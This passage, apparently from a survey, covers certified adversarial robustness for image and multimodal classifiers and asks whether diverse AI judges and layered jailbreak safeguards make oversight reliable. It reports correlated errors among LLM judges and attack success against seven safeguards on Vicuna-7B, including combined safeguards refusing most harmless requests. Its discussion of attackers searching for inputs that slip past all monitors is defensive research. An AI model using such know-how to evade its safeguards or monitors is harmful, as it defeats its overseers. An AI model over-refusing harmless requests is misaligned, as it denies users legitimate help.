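*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies certified detection to existing classifiers. The main drawback of such detection is that many clean images lack certificates too. In one test with σ = 0.5, a smoothed network labelled 64% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 38% were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5. A detector that required that radius would refuse or mislabel the other 62%.

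In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that a certificate doesn't show that an input is clean. An attacker who changes an image enough can produce one with the wrong label and a valid certificate. In their view, a missing certificate is the only reliable information a deployed system gets. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use them to work out where to search.

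### What an ensemble adds to a certificate

The smoothing proof holds for any classifier f, including an ensemble, and doesn't require the members to have different weaknesses. An ensemble increases the certified radius if it labels noisy copies of an input more consistently than a single network does. With σ = 0.5, raising the top label's share of the noisy copies from 80% to 90% increases the radius from 0.42 to 0.64.

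Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, compared a single smoothed network with an earlier weighted ensemble and four versions of their own, each with five networks. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each method labelled correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| Noise σ | Radius | Single network | Earlier ensemble | Best version of CEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
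| 0.25 | 0 | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |

Picking the best version for each row favours the new method, but the earlier ensemble also beat the single network throughout. The ensembles took about five times as long to run. More noise allowed larger radii but cut the single network's accuracy on clean images from 76% to 42%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this trade-off by choosing the noise level for each image, and shows that the proof still holds if the level stays constant within the certified region. The same framework can route images between smoothed models that specialise in different radii.

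These ensembles vote, but a disagreement detector could use certificates differently. If all its modules label a clean image correctly and at least one has a certificate of radius r, that module stays correct under any change up to r, so a wrong answer from another module will cause a disagreement. The guarantee therefore extends to the largest of the modules' radii. If two modules each certify 40% of images, at least one of them certifies 64% when their successes are independent, but only 40% when they certify the same images. Diverse modules would help here by certifying different images, provided that they all label clean images correctly.

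### Patches and masked copies

Certificates work better when the attacker can alter only a small patch, such as a sticker on a road sign. The defender makes many copies of the image and masks a different part of each, so that wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. That copy is the same with or without the attack, so if the model labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly, it will label this one correctly too. The attacker therefore can't make all the copies agree on a wrong label, and a detector that compares their labels will catch any patch that changes the answer.

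*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a detector that could certify nearly all the images it labelled correctly, for patches covering about 2% of the image. It is harder to guarantee the correct label without allowing the system to refuse an input. PatchCleanser, a leading masking defence, does this with two rounds of masks. On traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image, it certified only 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, because the networks often misclassified masked signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unpatched images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

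Gao and colleagues found that training a model to ignore random alterations removed much of the protection those alterations provided. Masks avoid this problem because one masked copy of the image no longer contains the attack. But certifying each sign took 666 runs of the network, and the tests used only digital patches.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) requires only that the right label stay among the model's top few predictions, and certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of images in tests with patches 96 pixels wide. A deployed system may receive an image that already contains a patch, and *MRCert* (2026) is designed to certify such images directly.

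### Certificates for several modalities

For a system with several modalities, the certificate has to cover simultaneous changes to all of them. MMCert, which Wang and colleagues present as the first certified defence for such systems, randomly samples a few elements from each modality, such as pixels from a camera image and a depth image. It runs the model on many samples and reports the most common label. A sample that contains no altered elements gives the same answer as before the attack. If q is the chance of drawing such a sample, the attack can take at most a share 1 − q of the votes from the top label and add at most the same share to another. Apart from small rounding terms, the label is safe if

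p_A − p_B ≥ 2 · (1 − q)

Suppose a system takes two images of 10,000 pixels each and samples 100 pixels from each, and an attacker alters ten pixels in each. A sample misses the altered pixels in one image about 90% of the time, and in both about 82% of the time. To be certified, the top label then needs a lead of about 36 percentage points. In tests on road segmentation and recognising emotions in video, Wang and colleagues found that MMCert gave stronger guarantees than a single-modality method extended to several modalities.

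Sampling can also remove the evidence the model needs. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but hateful together. A method like MMCert certified none of them, no matter what share of their elements it kept, because the model rarely recognised the hateful combination from a sample.

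Delattre and colleagues also proved that separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee robustness when both are changed. For example, a permitted change to either one might cut the "unsafe" label's share of the vote from 90% to 60%. Neither change alone would overturn the majority, but both together could. Their method adds noise to both inputs and calculates the worst combined effect. It certifies that a harmful input will stay above a low alarm threshold, which is easier than certifying a majority, but a filter with a low threshold may also flag more harmless inputs.

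A disagreement detector avoids this problem if each module uses only one modality and can do the task without the others. One module with a certificate for its own input is then enough to reveal the others' errors. This works for a camera and a radar that both detect cars, but not for the memes, because neither the picture nor the text is hateful without the other.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

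Most smoothing certificates cover changes up to a given overall length, while most attacks in earlier sections limit the change to each colour value. An attack that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to just under 3/255 per value. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the same radius covers only up to about 0.4/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

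In the CEAR tests, the best ensemble certified only 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and the single network 3%, at a radius of 1.75, which would cover the whole 8/255 budget. The best classifier without a certificate reaches 75.3% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest standard attacks. Part of this gap comes from the certificates. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes them as pessimistic by design, so a smoothed network may be much more robust than anyone can prove.

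Attackers can also use changes that the proof doesn't cover. A rotation may look harmless but be an enormous change when measured pixel by pixel, and a patch larger than the masks can get past a patch certificate. Text filters have similar limits. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a detector of harmful prompts had an average certified radius of zero at alarm thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. According to Jain and colleagues, current certificates fit individual perception components best, and certifying a whole multimodal model from input to text output remains difficult.

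Defenders can reply that a small guarantee is still useful alongside other measures. It forces the attacker to make a larger change, which people or other detectors may be more likely to notice. Klingner and colleagues' driving system, for example, caught large changes much more often than small ones, so a proof that covered the smallest changes would protect against those the system was most likely to miss. The combination might work less well than this suggests, because an attacker who had to make a larger change would design it to evade the detector.

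A correct certificate, unlike a test result, also stays valid when someone invents a better attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that planted special examples in the training data of two certified defences and found no violated certificates. With smoothing, the average radius was 0.061 on the planted examples and 0.449 on ordinary ones, so a defence with a good average can still leave some inputs with almost no protection.

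Cullen and colleagues accept that partial guarantees can improve security, but fear that users will take "certified" to mean that a system is safe and neglect their other defences. Users would then lose the benefit of combining measures.

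## Does diversity make AI oversight more reliable?

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, screen their prompts for harmful requests or review their actions, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. As with perception modules, the hope is that if several different models or filters monitor one system, whatever deceives one of them will not deceive the rest.

Much of the evidence concerns ordinary mistakes. These are a fairly easy test of diversity, because no attacker is searching for inputs on which the models fail together.

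### How alike language models' mistakes are

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement on multiple-choice questions exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that both models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own stated probabilities. For questions with n options, the chance agreement is

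a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first part covers both being right. The second covers both picking the same wrong option, if each spreads its errors evenly. With four options and two models that average 80%, the chance agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. Error consistency, the older measure used for image classifiers, ignores whether two wrong answers are the same. This one counts different wrong answers as disagreement, as a disagreement detector would.

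Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, how often two models agree when both are wrong. It also reports more such agreement between models that share a developer or base architecture.

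Similarity is also linked to biased grading. When Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. All the models predate February 2025.

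### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed this kind of data with a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ turns the total into a probability. In data from 72 models and 14,042 questions, allowing for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement and made it slightly negative for some pairs. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty, but found that mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

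The correction may remove too much, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If every model has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared as they added other developers' models. In a second set of 451 mostly open models, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share some structure beyond difficulty. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so the data alone can't settle the dispute.

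A mistake that the models share goes unnoticed whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share mistakes because the questions are hard, adding a more accurate model will help more than adding one from another developer.

### What a panel of models is worth

Suppose k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges would carry the same information:

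k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The same expression appeared under the square root in the toy calculation for joint attacks on encoders, and here too it levels off at 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges would not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

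The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. A detector that relies on disagreement would have missed all 29. If nine independent judges were each right about two-thirds of the time, they would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a somewhat lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. But the correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different providers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation in forecasting, with 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

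A second model still catches a useful share of mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of models on the same true-or-false claims, using 15 open models from five families. Each model's verdict was read from its internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. On average, the second model disagreed with the better model on about two-fifths of the better model's errors, which exposed them.

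Choosing the second model from a different family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. With one type of probe, it cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect was small because, by the joint-miss formula for two modules, only about half of the shared errors came from correlation, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. The share varied far more between particular pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn more by testing the actual pair than by checking who made each model.

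Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, one claim at a time, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

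Operators can also select models for measured diversity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them:

distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the compressed size of a text, and xy is the two answers joined together. If the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is 0.6. Similar answers compress better together, so their distance is smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that text length and the mix of characters could explain.

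They used the result to pick the 200 most diverse groups of five models and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. With majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy, and slightly more right answers. Requiring at least four of the five models to agree is closer to how a disagreement detector works. Under that rule, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

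### Seven safeguards under attack

Safeguards have to cope with people who are trying to get past them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed protected Vicuna-7B, a small and easily attacked model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual strings of characters
- a guard model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers
- two probes that read Vicuna's activations at different depths
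- an instruction that encourages Vicuna to refuse
- a voting system that runs Vicuna on randomly altered copies of the prompt

They attacked each safeguard separately, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs, and recorded which requests got a harmful answer. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations between these records ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are little evidence of shared weaknesses, because the baseline described earlier, the correlation between runs of the same attack with no safeguard, was 0.62.

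That baseline can only reflect the requests, the attack or the grading. It is the average of three comparisons between runs, which gave 0.56, 0.64 and 0.66. The most similar pair of safeguards exceeded it by 0.026, only about a quarter of the spread among those comparisons. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that they can't attribute the overlap to the safeguards' designs, but they don't conclude that the safeguards fail independently. The average correlation among the 15 pairs fell by 71% after adjustment for how often each request succeeded without any safeguard.

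Pairs that included the guard model had correlations near zero, but only because it blocked almost everything and left few failures to compare. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts past every safeguard, the text filter and one of the probes blocked none of them. Those two were perfectly correlated with each other and with having no safeguard, so measuring diversity is not very informative for filters that never respond to an attack.

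The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded under two attacks, and how many harmless requests the system refused out of 100 that resembled the harmful ones.

| Safeguards | Attack succeeds, first method | Attack succeeds, second method | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Voting over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
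| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not reported | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attack. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attack's success rate only from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

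When the safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them refused each of 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The complete system refused those 60 and another 23 that no single safeguard had refused, so an operator who had only tested the safeguards separately would have expected fewer refusals. The complete system behaves differently from its parts because two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, it refused 398.

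The guard model looked much weaker against the second attack, even though that attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. It let through 19%, compared with 22% for the unprotected model. The guard model seemed the safeguard most worth keeping, but its value also depended most on the choice of attack.

The grading adds some uncertainty. One author re-marked 618 answers without seeing the automated grades and judged 494 harmful, whereas the automated graders had judged 402 harmful. With these corrections, no pair without the guard model exceeded the baseline. A repeat on Llama 2, which refuses much more readily, was less informative because the attack on the unprotected model succeeded only 15% of the time, too rarely for stable correlations. The full set of safeguards also refused every harmless request. Both models are small and old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

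### What a second layer adds

A second layer can help even if its failures are correlated with the first layer's. If the first layer admits a share p₁ of attacks and the second admits a share q of those, adding the second layer lowers the success rate by

p₁ · (1 − q)

A second layer adds protection whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. In the earlier example of two modules that each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses halves the benefit expected from independent modules, but the second module still catches 45% of the attacks that get past the first.

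However, q depends on the attacker, who can look for prompts that pass both layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards this way, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards combined without the guard model admitted 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone, but the rate predicted from their separate results was 47%.

Their best evidence for layering is that the safeguards performed so differently against the two attacks. The instruction to refuse was useless against the first attack and the most effective safeguard against the second, while the guard model showed the reverse pattern. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming therefore has a good reason to use both safeguards. An attacker who combined the two methods might still get past them, and a longer search with the second method might defeat the instruction.

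Whether an extra layer is worth having depends on how many harmless requests it refuses. In the earlier example, 100 of a million inputs were attacks. If the first layer admits ten attacks and the second stops four of those, a 1% false refusal rate in the second layer means refusing up to 10,000 harmless requests to stop four attacks. That might be reasonable if the attacks seek help with biological weapons, but not if they seek mild insults. The operator could refuse fewer harmless requests by sending doubtful ones to a slower, more accurate check. On a live service, an extra layer also gives the operator another chance to detect attackers while they experiment.

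### What carries over to perception modules

The effect of shared failures is calculated the same way for safeguards as for encoders, and both need to be tested by attacking the whole system. Safeguards and encoders differ in several other ways.

Image attacks usually have a perturbation budget, so testers can measure whether each added encoder forces the attacker to make a larger change. Prompts have no natural equivalent, because the attacker can rewrite a prompt completely as long as the model still gives the harmful answer. The defenders' prediction about larger budgets and Tramèr's theorem, which depends on a distance between inputs, therefore have no direct counterpart for text.

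Encoders in a disagreement detector also perform the same task, such as identifying the object in a picture, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. The seven safeguards check for different things, so they can disagree when each is working correctly. For example, a filter for improbable text can correctly accept a fluent harmful request that the guard model rejects. Any one safeguard can therefore usually block a request, and adding another can only increase refusals of harmless requests, unless it changes the input to the others.

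That kind of interference is less likely with perception modules, because each can process the original image separately. The 23 unexpected refusals suggest a risk mainly in systems where one component alters the input to the next, for example by removing noise from an image before several encoders process it.

Text safeguards also lack an obvious equivalent of radar. Each of the seven safeguards examined the same prompt, the model's activations or its answer. For an AI agent that acts on a computer, the closest thing to a separate sensor may be an independent record of what it did, such as a log of the files it changed. A monitor could compare that log with the agent's account of its actions, as long as the agent can't edit the log.

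### People as one of the judges

People might add more diversity than another model would. In Kohli's study, the human annotators' labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favours people, though, because the study treated the label chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as the right answer.

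With images, the main worry is that changes designed to fool networks might also sway people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that they can when people see the picture only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested people without a time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. The attack's limit on changes to each colour value ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like, with an average bias of roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

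This effect is real but small, and choosing the more cat-like of two pictures is very different from mistaking a picture of something else for a cat. In a separate test, people had unlimited time to label pictures of cats and dogs with much larger changes, of up to 32 steps. They mislabeled 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of images with the same changes flipped upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may simply have covered up useful details.

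Other experiments found even less overlap between people and networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess how a machine will label such images, and suggests that people could help defend against attacks. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. People seldom chose the machines' label even for images that several networks had confidently labelled the same way. A disagreement detector would miss those images, so this result is particularly encouraging for human checks.

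Adversarially trained classifiers don't classify images as people do either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that made pairs of these classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the images predicted it only 49% to 51% of the time, but this partly reflects the design. Since the two classifiers in each pair disagreed, exactly one of them matched each answer, so their average had to be about 50%. Seventeen other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images provide a better comparison. They matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

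A person who says what a picture shows is therefore a good check on an encoder, at least when the attacker's changes are small. The practical problem is choosing which pictures to review. If people review only the inputs that set off an alarm, they will miss any joint attack that makes all the modules agree. Random checks can catch these attacks, but they find few when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a person who reviews 10,000 random inputs will see only one attack on average.

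Human review of text has another limit. Goel and colleagues point out that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve. Most people can recognise a dog in an altered photograph in a second, but checking a long computer program may take days.
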